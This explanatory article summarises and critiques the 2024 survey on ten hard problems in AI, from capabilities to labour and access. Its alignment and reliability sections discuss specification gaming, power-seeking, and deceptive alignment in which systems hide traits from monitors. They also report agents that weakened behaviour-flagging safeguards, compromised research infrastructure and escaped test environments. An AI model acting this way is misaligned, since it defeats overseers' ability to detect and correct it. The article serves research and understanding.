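# "Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right" (Leech et al., 2024)

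## Where the ten problems came from and how the survey was made

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), by Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, surveys research on artificial intelligence (AI) and its consequences for economies, governments and ordinary life. It is organised around a list of ten problems that James Manyika, a Google executive, compiled for AI2050, a philanthropic programme of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. For each problem, the authors outline the field, pick out recent work they consider significant and suggest ways forward. Near the end, they argue that precise versions of the problems are not impossible to solve. They posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 6 February 2024 and revised it on 19 April. It has 75 pages, a 19-page supplement and about 600 references.

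Gavin Leech, Misha Yagudin, Alexander Briand and Aleksandr Zhuravlev of Arb Research, a research consultancy, wrote the analysis of the individual problems. Leech was also at the University of Bristol. Simson Garfinkel, of the software company BasisTech, edited the analysis. He alone wrote the introduction, the conclusion and the discussion of whether the problems are solvable, and he wrote the historical background with Leech.

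### AI2050 and its question

Schmidt Futures, the Schmidts' philanthropic organisation, launched AI2050 in February 2022 with a commitment of $125 million over five years. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, co-chairs the programme with Manyika. Schmidt Futures traced the idea to *The Age of AI*, a book that Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Dan Huttenlocher, and to an issue of the journal *Daedalus* on AI and society that Manyika edited. Part of the survey's title also appears in an interview in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Spring 2022 Bulletin* (2022), where Manyika said that AI was worth pursuing but that there was "a long list of things we must get right".

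AI2050 uses the list to guide its spending. Schmidt Sciences, the charity that now runs the programme, makes awards for work on one or more of the listed problems and chooses recipients through closed nominations. Schmidt Futures (2022) named fifteen early-career fellows in November 2022, each eligible for up to $300,000 over two years, and Schmidt Sciences (2024) added nineteen more in March 2024. The 2026 cohort has 28 fellows, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

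The survey had ties to the people behind the list. A grant from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation helped pay for it, as did a research residency, the Schelling Residency. In their acknowledgments, Leech and colleagues credit Schmidt and Manyika with the original list. They also thank several people for comments, including Mike Belinsky, an adviser to AI2050, and four of its first early-career fellows, Connor Coley, Karina Vold, John Zerilli and Huan Zhang. The authors show some independence from their sponsor, writing for instance that extra effort on capabilities, the first item on the programme's list, may do less good than effort on the other nine. But they took the ten categories as given, so the paper is more useful as a guide to the research under each heading than as evidence that these are the right ten headings.

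Manyika framed the list with a thought experiment: "It's 2050. AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society. What happened?" Answering it means naming the problems that people solved and the opportunities they took. Leech and colleagues use this framing in every section heading, typically in the form "By 2050, we will have solved" a given problem. They call the headings subjunctive because each one holds only if the effort succeeds. The headings describe a world in which things went well, with no estimate of how likely that world is, though anyone who opens the paper in the middle could easily mistake them for forecasts.

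Working backwards from success has an advantage over listing dangers because it brings in a wider range of problems. A list of risks would hardly include the beneficial uses of AI or the meaning of human life alongside it, and a list of commercial opportunities would cover little about relations between states. The thought experiment includes all of these, since a world in which AI cured diseases but impoverished most workers would not count as success, and neither would a prosperous world that ended in war.

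The headings all have the same date, which hides differences in timing. A method for controlling very powerful systems is useful only if it arrives before those systems do, but people can take as long as they like to work out what a good life with AI looks like. The headings also hide conflicts between the problems. Leech et al. point out in their review of capabilities that faster progress leaves society less time to prepare, yet in the headings all ten efforts succeed together, without trade-offs. And because more powerful AI is one of the ten successes, the list has no obvious place for a future that went well because people chose not to build certain systems.

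The table lists the ten Hard Problems (HP1 to HP10) in plain words. Its last column shows the four groups used in the June 2023 version of Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*.

| Problem | By 2050, people will have… | Group in the June 2023 list |
|---|---|---|
| HP1 | overcome the scientific and technical limits of current AI | Capabilities |
| HP2 | made AI safe, secure and reliable enough to trust where mistakes are costly | Capabilities |
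| HP3 | kept increasingly powerful AI under control and in line with human intentions | Capabilities |
| HP4 | used AI for game-changing advances in fields such as health, climate and science | Impact |
| HP5 | handled AI's economic disruption and taken its economic opportunities | Impact |
| HP6 | opened AI's development to countries and groups with little part in it today | Impact |
| HP7 | learned to research and deploy AI responsibly in very different societies | Responsibility |
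| HP8 | managed misuse of AI and rivalry over it between states and other powerful actors | Responsibility |
| HP9 | adapted institutions fast enough to keep up with AI and benefit from it | Co-evolve |
| HP10 | worked out what it means to be human in the age of AI | Co-evolve |

Manyika groups safety and alignment under capabilities because he thinks AI worth having must also be safe and earn public trust. Leech and colleagues drop his groups and treat capabilities, safety and alignment as separate problems. HP1 covers what systems can do at their best or on average, HP2 covers their worst case, and HP3 covers whether a competent system pursues what people want.

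### What counts as solving a problem

The updated list defines solving much more loosely than in arithmetic, where "Solved what it means to be human" would sound absurd. Solving a problem can mean solving it outright, making dramatic advances on it, or making "progress sufficient to stay significantly ahead of the challenges" as AI and its uses change.

Staying ahead is the only sensible standard for some of the ten problems. In HP2, for example, attackers adapt to every defence, so nobody will ever finish securing AI systems. The standard fits HP10 less well, since it's hard to say what being ahead of a question about meaning would involve. The definition also gives no way to measure "significantly" ahead, so two people could agree on every fact about how a government handles AI in 2050 and still disagree about whether it meets the standard.

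In a later essay for the 2024 collection *The Digitalist Papers*, which Wladawsky-Berger (2024) summarises, Manyika condensed the ten problems to five and attached markers of progress to each. Alignment with increasingly powerful AI, which had been part of the capabilities group a year earlier, became a separate problem. An economist or engineer could in principle measure a few of the markers, such as whether AI that assists workers has a bigger effect than AI that displaces them, or whether training and using AI takes orders of magnitude fewer resources. Others set the bar very low. For the question of what it means to be human, the old HP10, one marker is that new ways of thinking about it have emerged and that people are vigorously debating them, so debate alone would go a long way towards meeting it. Manyika conceded that the selection might be "an idiosyncratic view" and invited readers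 to propose better ones.

Leech and colleagues also lower the bar, but differently from Manyika. Their introduction offers hope only for partial solutions, and only to "suitably sharpened versions" of the problems. Sharpening a problem means replacing it with a narrower one that someone might finish, whereas staying ahead of a problem leaves it as broad as it was and accepts that the work never ends.

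### The survey's wording and the updated list

Schmidt Futures said at the launch that it would update the list often. The June 2023 version was still the current one on the programme's website in August 2026. Leech and colleagues finished their main literature review in January 2023, before that update, so they may have followed the earlier list where their wording differs from the June version. The differences matter to anyone who uses the numbers as labels, because the same number can cover different subjects in the paper and the June list.

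Bias is the clearest example of a topic that the updated list and the survey place under different problems. In the updated list, bias and fairness come first among the examples under HP2, ahead of toxic output, misinformation and privacy. The survey's HP2 is about how to make worst-case performance acceptable and how to prove that it is. The survey discusses all four topics under HP7, alongside the working conditions of the people who label training data and the carbon emissions of large models. The placement affects how a problem is approached. Under HP2, a biased hiring tool looks like a faulty product that engineers should test and repair before release, while HP7 naturally raises the questions of who chose to deploy it, whom it harms and whether those people can appeal.

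Other subjects have moved too. Manyika's examples for HP7 include responsible approaches to open-source release, which the survey discusses mainly under HP6, where it compares publishing a model outright with letting people use it through a controlled service. The updated list places intellectual property under HP5, the economic problem, while the survey mentions it under HP7, as a complaint about training data. The June 2023 list includes John Maynard Keynes's "permanent problem", how people would live well once free of economic need, in its wording of HP10, but the survey opens its section on HP5 with Keynes.

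The scope of some headings also differs. The survey's HP6 is about "democratizing" access to AI and participation in its development. The updated version drops that verb and adds the beneficial use of AI, which is a much broader subject because far more people will use AI than will help build it. HP8 in the updated list mentions companies as well as countries, and its examples include verifiable treaties and governing the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person. HP4 is easier to satisfy in the updated list, which requires game-changing contributions to only "one or more" of humanity's greatest challenges. The survey's heading sets no such minimum and lists health, climate, basic science and mathematics.

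### How the authors chose their sources

According to the introduction, the survey covers significant work from 2017 to 2022, and a note in the abstract gives January 2023 as the cut-off for the literature. Leech and colleagues made a labelled exception for HP1, which in their view moved so fast that a 2024 update was "mandatory". Other sections also include later material, but without a label. The section on institutions mentions an international summit and congressional hearings from 2023, and the one on alignment refers readers to a separate, informal review for the position in 2024. Readers therefore have to check a claim's source to know how old it is. Leech and colleagues warned that many of their specific claims about AI's limitations might well be invalid within one or two years.

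It is harder to establish how the authors found and selected the literature. According to the introduction, the supplement presents the methodology. The supplement contains further references for each problem, the sources behind a comparison of published AI principles, and a statistical model of conference workshops. It includes no databases, search terms, or criteria for including a work, and no count of the works the authors read and rejected. Which works counted as "significant" therefore depended on the authors' judgment.

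That matters more because the field is large. By the survey's own figure, researchers were publishing 240,000 papers a year on technical AI by 2022. The survey has some 600 references to cover that literature and the economics, law, international relations and philosophy of AI. In a condensed version on Leech's website, Garfinkel, Leech and colleagues put the full text at about 43,000 words, or roughly 4,000 per problem before subtracting the history and the supplement. They made their bibliography public as an online library, so anyone can check what they included, but not why they left the rest out. The survey is best read as a selection by well-read people, and the absence of a topic is not evidence that no one had worked on it.

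"Ten Hard Problems" acknowledges that it leaves out articles in languages other than English, as reviews commonly do. This appears in the supplement, in a passage on how AI translation could widen access to knowledge. The exclusion matters most for HP6, which concerns the countries that have little say in AI's development, and for HP8, where China is one of the two leading powers and much of its domestic debate is in Chinese.

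The workshop model was an attempt to survey AI research quantitatively. The authors collected text about workshop presentations at five large AI conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS) from 2017 to 2023. They ran it through BERTopic, a program that groups documents with similar language. Each group's label consisted of its three most common words, plus a readable name that the authors added. They hoped to test whether the ten Hard Problems are a fairly natural way of dividing up AI research, and to discover schools of thought that cut across the field.

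They concluded that the method offers "only weak evidence" on the ten categories, because the workshops mostly treat AI in a purely technical sense. Even that may overstate the evidence. A collection of machine-learning workshops was unlikely to yield a cluster on labour markets or the meaning of life, however natural those categories were, so the model had little chance of confirming the list or providing evidence against it. The result for schools of thought was blurry, with trustworthiness, interpretability, explainability, AI safety and algorithmic fairness forming separate groups with overlapping content.

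Leech et al. ran the model once without adjusting its settings, so they did not tune it to give a flattering picture. They then manually removed the groups they considered spurious. They acknowledge that any such dataset can be divided in many ways, and a single run cannot show which groups would reappear in a second. The division into ten problems still rests on the judgement of Schmidt, Manyika and the experts they consulted.

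## Capabilities, assurance, alignment and beneficial uses

"Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right" distinguishes its first three problems by the kind of failure each covers. For example, a hospital might compare two programs that read mammograms. The first is right on 99% of ordinary scans but misses obvious tumours when a clinic uses an unfamiliar scanner. The second is right on 96% and passes unfamiliar scans to a doctor. The first program is better on capabilities (HP1), but the second is better on assurance (HP2), which concerns worst-case performance.

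Now suppose the hospital trains a program to minimise the number of diagnoses that patients later dispute, and it learns to write reports too vague to dispute. The program is competent at something the hospital never wanted, which is a failure of alignment (HP3). Extra capability makes such failures worse, because a more capable system finds more ways to score well.

### HP1: how far deep learning can go

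The survey's account of HP1 is about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Between 2010 and 2020, the computation used in the largest training runs grew by ten orders of magnitude, and performance kept rising with it. Researchers have fitted curves, known as scaling laws, that predict a model's error from its size, training data and computation. When Leech et al. wrote the survey, these curves had held over eight orders of magnitude of computation. But they don't predict which abilities a larger model will have, so the survey lists six open questions. Five come from Carla Zoe Cremer's study of where AI experts disagree, and Leech et al. added the last.

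- Do neural networks form good abstract representations?
- Does their ability to generalise justify optimism about deep learning?
- Can deep learning build compact causal models of its environment, and does it need to?
- Will long-term planning emerge from training in sufficiently complex environments?
- Does learning require intervening in a real environment, and can deep learning support that?
- Can deep learning manage with only a few examples, as the human brain seems to?

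The comparison in the last question may be too favorable to people. As the survey's supplement notes, a human brain starts life with biases from millions of years of evolution, which amount to a long pretraining run.

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, but critics attribute the jump to how researchers score the tests. Leech and colleagues side with the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who notes that a hard task is many small tasks that must all go right. If a task has 20 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Both sides are partly right, because success on the whole task does jump, but researchers can predict the jump by measuring the steps. Developers cannot test every task, so they release models without knowing the limits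 of what those models can do.

### The memorisation estimate

The survey's 2024 update considers a different doubt, that language models merely recite their training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so outsiders can't check whether it contained a given answer. Leech and colleagues reject the strongest version, that all apparent reasoning is recall, but estimate that most tasks are 20 to 60% memorisation, measured by how far performance drops on problems constructed to be new to the model. Their source is Wu, Qiu and colleagues' *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023).

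Wu and colleagues took 11 tasks and changed a background rule in each while keeping the method of reasoning the same. For addition, they moved from base 10 to base 9, where eight plus one is written as 10. For programming, they invented a version of Python that counts list items from one instead of zero. They also tested whether a model had understood the altered rule by giving it an easier task, such as finding the next whole number in base 9. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, passed that test 90% of the time.

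The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when prompted to think step by step. The last column gives the drop as a share of the original score, which is the closest match to the survey's definition. Wu and colleagues did not calculate this share themselves.

| Task and altered rule | Usual rule | Altered rule | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction, from premises that defy common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 16% |
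| Judging whether chess openings are legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 39% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET, with one rule inverted | 100% | 61% | 39% |
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 61% |
| Predicting what a program does, with lists counted from one | 73.5% | 24.8% | 66% |
| Placing objects by compass direction, with the axes rotated by 180 degrees | 98% | 9% | 91% |

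These drops are poor measures of recall. In the chess task, half the openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 39%, but its margin over guessing fell by about 90%. The addition figure depends heavily on the prompt. When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples before the question, accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%, against 99.9% in base 10, and the relative drop fell from 61% to under 12%. The model and its training data were the same with both prompts, so the share of its arithmetic that it had memorised can't have changed.

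Wu and colleagues warn that an altered task may be harder, in which case the drop overstates memorisation. The drop could also understate it, because some of the altered tasks probably appear in training data too. Even so, they have good evidence that familiarity matters. GPT-4 did much better in base 16, which programmers use, than in base 9, although base 9 is closer to ordinary arithmetic. With four-digit numbers, it got 83% of sums right in base 10 but only 15% in base 9. The 20 to 60% range is best taken as a measure of how brittle the models of early 2023 were when a familiar rule changed.

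### AI's part in AI research

Leech and colleagues describe a possible "virtuous cycle" in which AI speeds up AI research in four ways. AI can improve the inputs to research, for instance by cutting the energy use of data centres or improving chip designs. It can help researchers, mainly by suggesting code. It can do some of their work for them, as when one neural network searches for a better design for another. And a model can improve itself directly, as game-playing systems do when they train against copies of themselves.

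The survey's main figure for the second kind was that AI suggested 3% of new code at Google. By October 2026 AI was writing most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The share of code that AI writes is evidently a weak guide to the pace of research.

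OpenAI has published more direct measures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which came out in November and is summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed without human help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, which is relevant to Cremer's question about planning. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may not be due to capability alone.

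Automating part of a project can only speed it up so much, because the rest still takes time. If agents finished half of the work instantly, the project would only go twice as fast. In its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects the least automatable tasks to become the bottlenecks, and it expects computing power to limit progress as well. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but people still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents produced. OpenAI nonetheless believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research.

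Google DeepMind's position is unclear. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. By that broad definition, much of what the survey listed as help for researchers already counts as recursive self-improvement. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* says that a recursive process would accelerate capabilities exponentially, but none of these figures establishes that.

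### HP2: making the worst case acceptable

Most advanced models are far less reliable than engineers normally require. For HP2, Leech and colleagues borrow the "Swiss cheese" model from safety engineering, in which defences are layered so that an accident happens only when a hazard passes through a hole in every layer. Their layers are careful practice among developers and users, monitoring, robustness and alignment.

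Monitoring includes trying to understand what happens inside a network. Researchers may work out exactly what function one part of it computes, find the neurons that respond to a concept such as a fork in chess, or identify the pixels that led it to recognise an object. Robustness means performing properly, or failing gracefully, in unusual conditions. Developers can add noise to the training data, make the data more varied and attack the system to find its weak points. Since every system learns from past data and is then used on new data, it always faces some inputs unlike those it trained on. A system that detects such inputs can refuse to act on them, provided that it isn't overconfident, as modern networks tend to be.

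Formal verification is more ambitious because it aims to prove mathematically that a network meets a specification for every input in some range, including untested ones. The survey reports impressive results for networks of up to about 100,000 neurons, whereas the leading models of the time had billions or trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Another difficulty is writing the specification. Nobody knows how to express "does no harm" as a formula, although engineers can specify simpler requirements, such as that a small change to an image should not change its label.

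Redundancy looks like an easier route to reliability. In the supplement's example, a self-driving car has two stop-sign detectors, each 99.9% reliable, and stops when either one detects a sign. If their misses are independent, both miss the same sign with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, so the pair is 99.9999% reliable.

Leech and colleagues add that failures in machine perception are usually correlated, though they don't estimate how much this reduces reliability. Suppose half of each detector's misses come from a shared cause, such as glare that blinds both. Both detectors then miss a sign with probability of about 0.0005, since the chance of their other misses coinciding is negligible (0.0005 × 0.0005), so the pair is about 99.95% reliable. Out of a million signs, one detector would miss 1,000, two independent detectors would miss one, and this pair would miss about 500.

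Attackers make the correlation worse because they look for inputs that fool every model. Researchers cited in the survey found that models with different designs, trained on different parts of the data, misclassified the same adversarial examples, meaning inputs altered to cause an error. Layered defences have the same problem, since two defences built on similar models may share weaknesses. The AI systems being monitored may also weaken these defences. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

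### HP3: competent systems with the wrong aims

People disagree about values, so Leech and colleagues treat intent alignment, which requires a system to at least try to do what its user intends, as a goal that most could share. The most familiar failure is specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated measure while defeating its purpose. In 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using ratings from people who watched through a fixed camera. The hand ended up hovering between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping and was easier to learn. Researchers could have added a second camera, but the next loophole would have needed another fix, and people can't list everything they care about in advance.

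Systems may also acquire aims that nobody specified. Money, influence and continued operation are useful for many different goals, so a capable planner might pursue them whatever its final goal. The survey cites a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that optimal and near-optimal policies (rules for choosing actions) seek power under fairly general conditions. In a simplified example, a machine can either switch itself off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on, which leaves nine others within reach. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of the ten outcomes highest, there is a 90% chance that its best plan begins with staying on.

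The theorem therefore concerns what is best for most goals in a formal environment. It does not show that training produces an optimal policy, or that a trained network pursues the reward used to train it. Training also does not draw goals at random, because developers choose the data and rewards, and they might end up with one of the goals for which switching off is best. The result gives a reason to look for power-seeking in trained systems, but only observing those systems can show whether they seek power. Leech and colleagues judged power-seeking uncommon in the systems of their day, because most could not plan well enough to benefit from it.

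"Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right" describes deceptive alignment as perhaps the greatest risk. A deceptively aligned system learns to detect monitoring and hides undesirable traits that would be penalized. This goes further than deceiving an opponent, as the Diplomacy-playing system Cicero did despite being trained for honesty, because the system misleads the people responsible for correcting it.

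Human feedback, the main alignment method the survey describes, could encourage such deception. People rate samples of a system's output, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the system until that model scores its output highly. This rewards output that looks good to raters, which works only when they can check it. They can't check a translation into a language they don't read, or a proof thousands of pages long. A system capable of planning can avoid penalties by behaving well or by misbehaving only where nobody will notice, and both earn the same ratings. Heavier penalties don't help tell the two apart, and they favour deception that is more patient and harder to detect.

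Several of the proposed remedies use AI to supervise AI. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, suggested handing parts of alignment research to machine-learning systems. Paul Christiano proposed an interpreter that would extract what a system internally represents as true, regardless of its output. Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to judge the output of other language models, which made the work more than ten times faster. All three would ease the shortage of human attention, but a supervisor that resembles the system it supervises may miss the same errors.

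AI systems that are each aligned could still cause harm by interacting badly, a problem that Leech and colleagues mention only in a diagram caption. They add there that many developers would have to adopt any alignment method, so it must add little to training costs and barely reduce performance. A company that would lose customers by making its system safer has a reason to skip the safeguards.

Agents have since got past the limits that developers set for them. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and for two weeks paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. In November EconoTimes reported that California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state's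 attorney general, its agents escaped testing environments. From outside, an escape can look the same whether the agent is gaming a specification by leaving its test environment to finish a task faster or seeking power by leaving to gather resources for later. Stronger containment, which belongs to HP2, would restrain the agent in both cases but wouldn't remove the cause of its behavior.

### HP4: who gains from AI

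According to Leech and colleagues, AI most benefits fields that have plenty of data, strong theory and fairly stable conditions. Protein science fits this description well, and the AlphaFold system increased the number of predicted protein structures a hundredfold. Strong theory can even make up for missing data. Exact simulations of quantum systems are very slow, but they produce perfectly labelled examples that researchers can use to train a fast approximate model, which lets them search far more materials.

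The survey's example from mathematics was a new algorithm for multiplying matrices that worked only in a narrow setting. Mathematics has strong theory and perfectly stable conditions. It also has easy and reliable checking, a factor missing from the survey's pattern, since a program such as Lean can verify a formal proof step by step. Programming shares some of that advantage. OpenAI's Codex, a version of its language model GPT-3 with heavy extra training on code, wrote bug-free programs 29% of the time on a small set of basic problems, while GPT-3 itself solved none. Researchers then made further gains by training with feedback from a compiler or interpreter, the software that translates or runs a program.

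Medicine has no such checker, and the survey's evidence from it was discouraging. In 2016 the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. By 2022 around 40% of European radiologists used AI tools, but that is far from replacement and doesn't prove that the tools help. The research behind such tools was often poor. In one review, only 12.5% of diagnostic and prognostic studies had a test set, meaning cases held back from training to check whether the model works on new patients. Another review examined 62 models for diagnosing Covid from medical images and found none of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, underlying biases or both. Covid was an especially bad case by the survey's criteria, since the disease was new and conditions kept changing. Neither review shows how well a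 properly tested system could diagnose patients.

Even an accurate system might not spread quickly. Leech et al. attribute part of AI's slow uptake in hospitals to awkward workflows, local conditions and a lack of evidence that the tools are worth their cost. They found little data on savings, apart from one study that estimated 10 to 19% for a single procedure. The AI products earning money at the time were mostly in areas such as art, copywriting and customer service, where mistakes do little harm. Because a missed tumour can do great harm, a hospital has to consider a system's worst-case performance as well as its average before using it.

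## Work, access, responsible use, states, institutions and meaning

The remaining hard problems, from employment (HP5) to what it means to be human (HP10), arise even when the technology works. For example, a hospital that trusts its mammogram program must still decide what its radiologists will do.

### HP5: whether new work replaces lost jobs

In 1966 a US national commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Leech and colleagues reply that this is reassuring only if new jobs appear about as fast as old ones disappear, and that AI may upset this balance. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe four effects that could help preserve it.

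- **Productivity.** Automation lowers prices, customers buy more, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do.
- **Capital accumulation.** Automation encourages investment, which raises demand for people who work alongside the new equipment.
- **Deepening of automation.** Engineers improve machines that have already replaced people, so output rises and nobody else loses a job.
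- **New tasks.** AI makes it affordable to do labour-intensive work that nobody did before.

Cheaper goods and better machines help workers only while some tasks remain for people, and new tasks help them only if AI can't do those too. All four effects should therefore weaken as AI becomes more general. Leech et al. don't estimate the size of any of them.

Forecasts of which jobs are at risk have a poor record. A widely cited study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of American workers at risk of displacement within 20 years, but gave visual artists a 4% risk. About a decade later, image generators were producing commercial art. One miss doesn't refute a 4% forecast, but none of the classic studies predicted this, including one published less than four years before it happened.

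OpenAI researchers instead estimated how many of a worker's tasks a language model could affect. By their figures, 19% of American workers might have at least half of their tasks affected. A worker may simply do an affected task faster, so this isn't a forecast of job losses, but economists can use such estimates to compare what has happened in more and less exposed occupations.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records for millions of American workers and found no widespread loss of jobs. But by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. According to the study's summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group from November 2022 and grew by about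 10% in the other. Out of every 100 initial jobs, that leaves 89 in the exposed group and 110 in the other, so nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed work rather than a fall in exposed work.

Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks. This suggests that AI may be the cause, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't treat the figures as proof. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show smaller gaps.

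Danish evidence points the other way. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of chatbot use to official records and found no effect on earnings or hours. They could rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same for early-career jobs. Employers did, however, reorganise tasks and add new ones, such as overseeing AI.

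The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different countries, periods and outcomes. The Danish results run to late 2024, while the American gap was still widening in mid-2026. Together they make it very unlikely that employment collapsed across the board before 2025, but they don't settle whether AI is now making it harder for young people to find a first job.

### Growth, wages and policy

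Leech and colleagues were equally cautious about growth. In rich countries, growth in total factor productivity (output that economists can't attribute to more labour or capital) had slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1970s to 1.0% in 2016. One explanation is delay, since technologies such as electrification took about 25 years on average to have a large effect. For the longer term, the survey relies on four scenarios from the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek:

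- Growth slows, perhaps to below zero.
- Growth rises permanently to a higher rate, as it did in the Industrial Revolution.
- Growth keeps accelerating without limit, but output remains finite at every date.
- Growth accelerates so quickly that output becomes infinite by a particular date.

Doubling times clarify the difference between the last two. If an economy doubles in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, and so on, it fits infinitely many doublings into 40 years. If the doublings instead take 20 years, 10, 6.7, 5 and so on (20 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4), growth still accelerates without limit, but infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long, so output never becomes infinite. Leech and colleagues acknowledge that infinite output is physically impossible, but argue that the equation that predicts it might still describe a brief transition better than steady growth does.

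Even very fast growth might not raise wages. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later version of their review, Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share of income. If output grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 6%, total pay would stay the same, and if the share fell to 3%, total pay would halve. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how scarce natural resources are.

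The survey's policy options include a universal basic income, whose effects are very uncertain, and hiring incentives for companies. If the American findings are right, incentives to hire beginners would address the problem more directly than a payment to everyone. Leech and colleagues also suggest using AI to help design policy, but their examples aren't encouraging. One system set taxes only in a simulated economy. Another sorted unemployed people into categories, and Poland's labour ministry had to dismantle it after widespread reports that it was inaccurate.

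### HP6: who gets to build AI

The survey separates inequality within countries from inequality between them. In North America, women make up less than 25% of computer scientists with doctorates, and Black people less than 2%. Internationally, 59% of leading AI researchers work in the United States. A group of countries with more than half the world's population accounts for 10%, although that figure is based only on authors at one conference in 2019.

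Reducing one kind of inequality can worsen the other. If a Nigerian researcher moves to California, the American workforce becomes more diverse and Nigeria loses an expert. Such losses tend to last. In a 2021 survey of 1,334 people completing computing doctorates in the United States, only 9% planned to leave the country.

Companies have also overtaken universities in building large-scale AI systems. Academia's share fell from about 70% in 2000 to about 15% in 2020, though the number of academic systems may still have risen if the total grew enough. Cost is the greater problem. Google spent about $10 million on computing to train one 2020 model, T5. Universities also can't teach or test the best methods if companies keep them private. Leech and colleagues mention a proposed public computing cluster for American researchers. They also discuss citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen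 people study a technical question and make substantive decisions about it. They warn, however, that token participation can give legitimacy to a project without changing it.

Developers can widen access by publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify it, but the developer can't take it back or stop people from removing its safeguards. Structured access avoids this loss of control by keeping the model on the developer's computers. Users send requests over the internet, so they don't need expensive hardware, and the developer can block dangerous output and tighten controls when it finds problems.

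Structured access makes users dependent on the provider, which can cut them off because of censorship or political sanctions. The provider can also change the model without telling anyone, so researchers who repeat an experiment and get a different result can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or the model has changed. Providers could solve much of that problem by keeping dated versions available, but users would still have no say in who gets access. Structured access therefore does more to help people use AI than to help them take part in its development, even though the survey's heading is about participation in development.

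### HP7: putting principles into practice

Some of the harms under HP7 begin before anyone uses a model. The people who label training data are mainly in poorer countries and often work in bad conditions, and training consumes energy. Once in use, a model may discriminate, spread misinformation, expose private information or help a government watch its citizens.

The evidence for these harms varies in quality. Outside estimates of emissions are unreliable, and at least one was wrong by a factor of about 100. The evidence on a Michigan system for detecting welfare fraud is much clearer, because reviewers found that 93% of its accusations were mistaken. Such a system can still look accurate overall. For example, if it checks 100,000 claimants, correctly accuses all 70 who committed fraud and wrongly accuses 930 others, it classifies 99% of claimants correctly even though 93% of its accusations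 are wrong. A quick appeal matters more to the people accused than the system's overall accuracy, but Leech and colleagues note that appeals are frequently impossible.

Governments, companies and other bodies have responded with statements of principle, and one review found 84 of them. According to the survey, these are usually "orphaned", with no technical agenda or policy proposal clearly attached. However, the survey's supplement lists 18 sets of principles, of which four have associated legislation, another eight have a technical agenda, and six have neither, so "usually" is too strong for this sample. The 18 come mostly from prominent organisations, and lesser-known statements may well do worse.

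An agenda also doesn't ensure that anyone follows the principles. Sigfrids and colleagues (2022), in *How Should Public Administrations Foster the Ethical Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence?*, similarly argue that the main difficulty is combining values and tools into something organisations can apply, rather than a shortage of either. The omissions may be more revealing. Leech et al. found that industry's principles left out the coming shock to employment, AI regulation and environmental sustainability, all subjects on which action might cost companies money.

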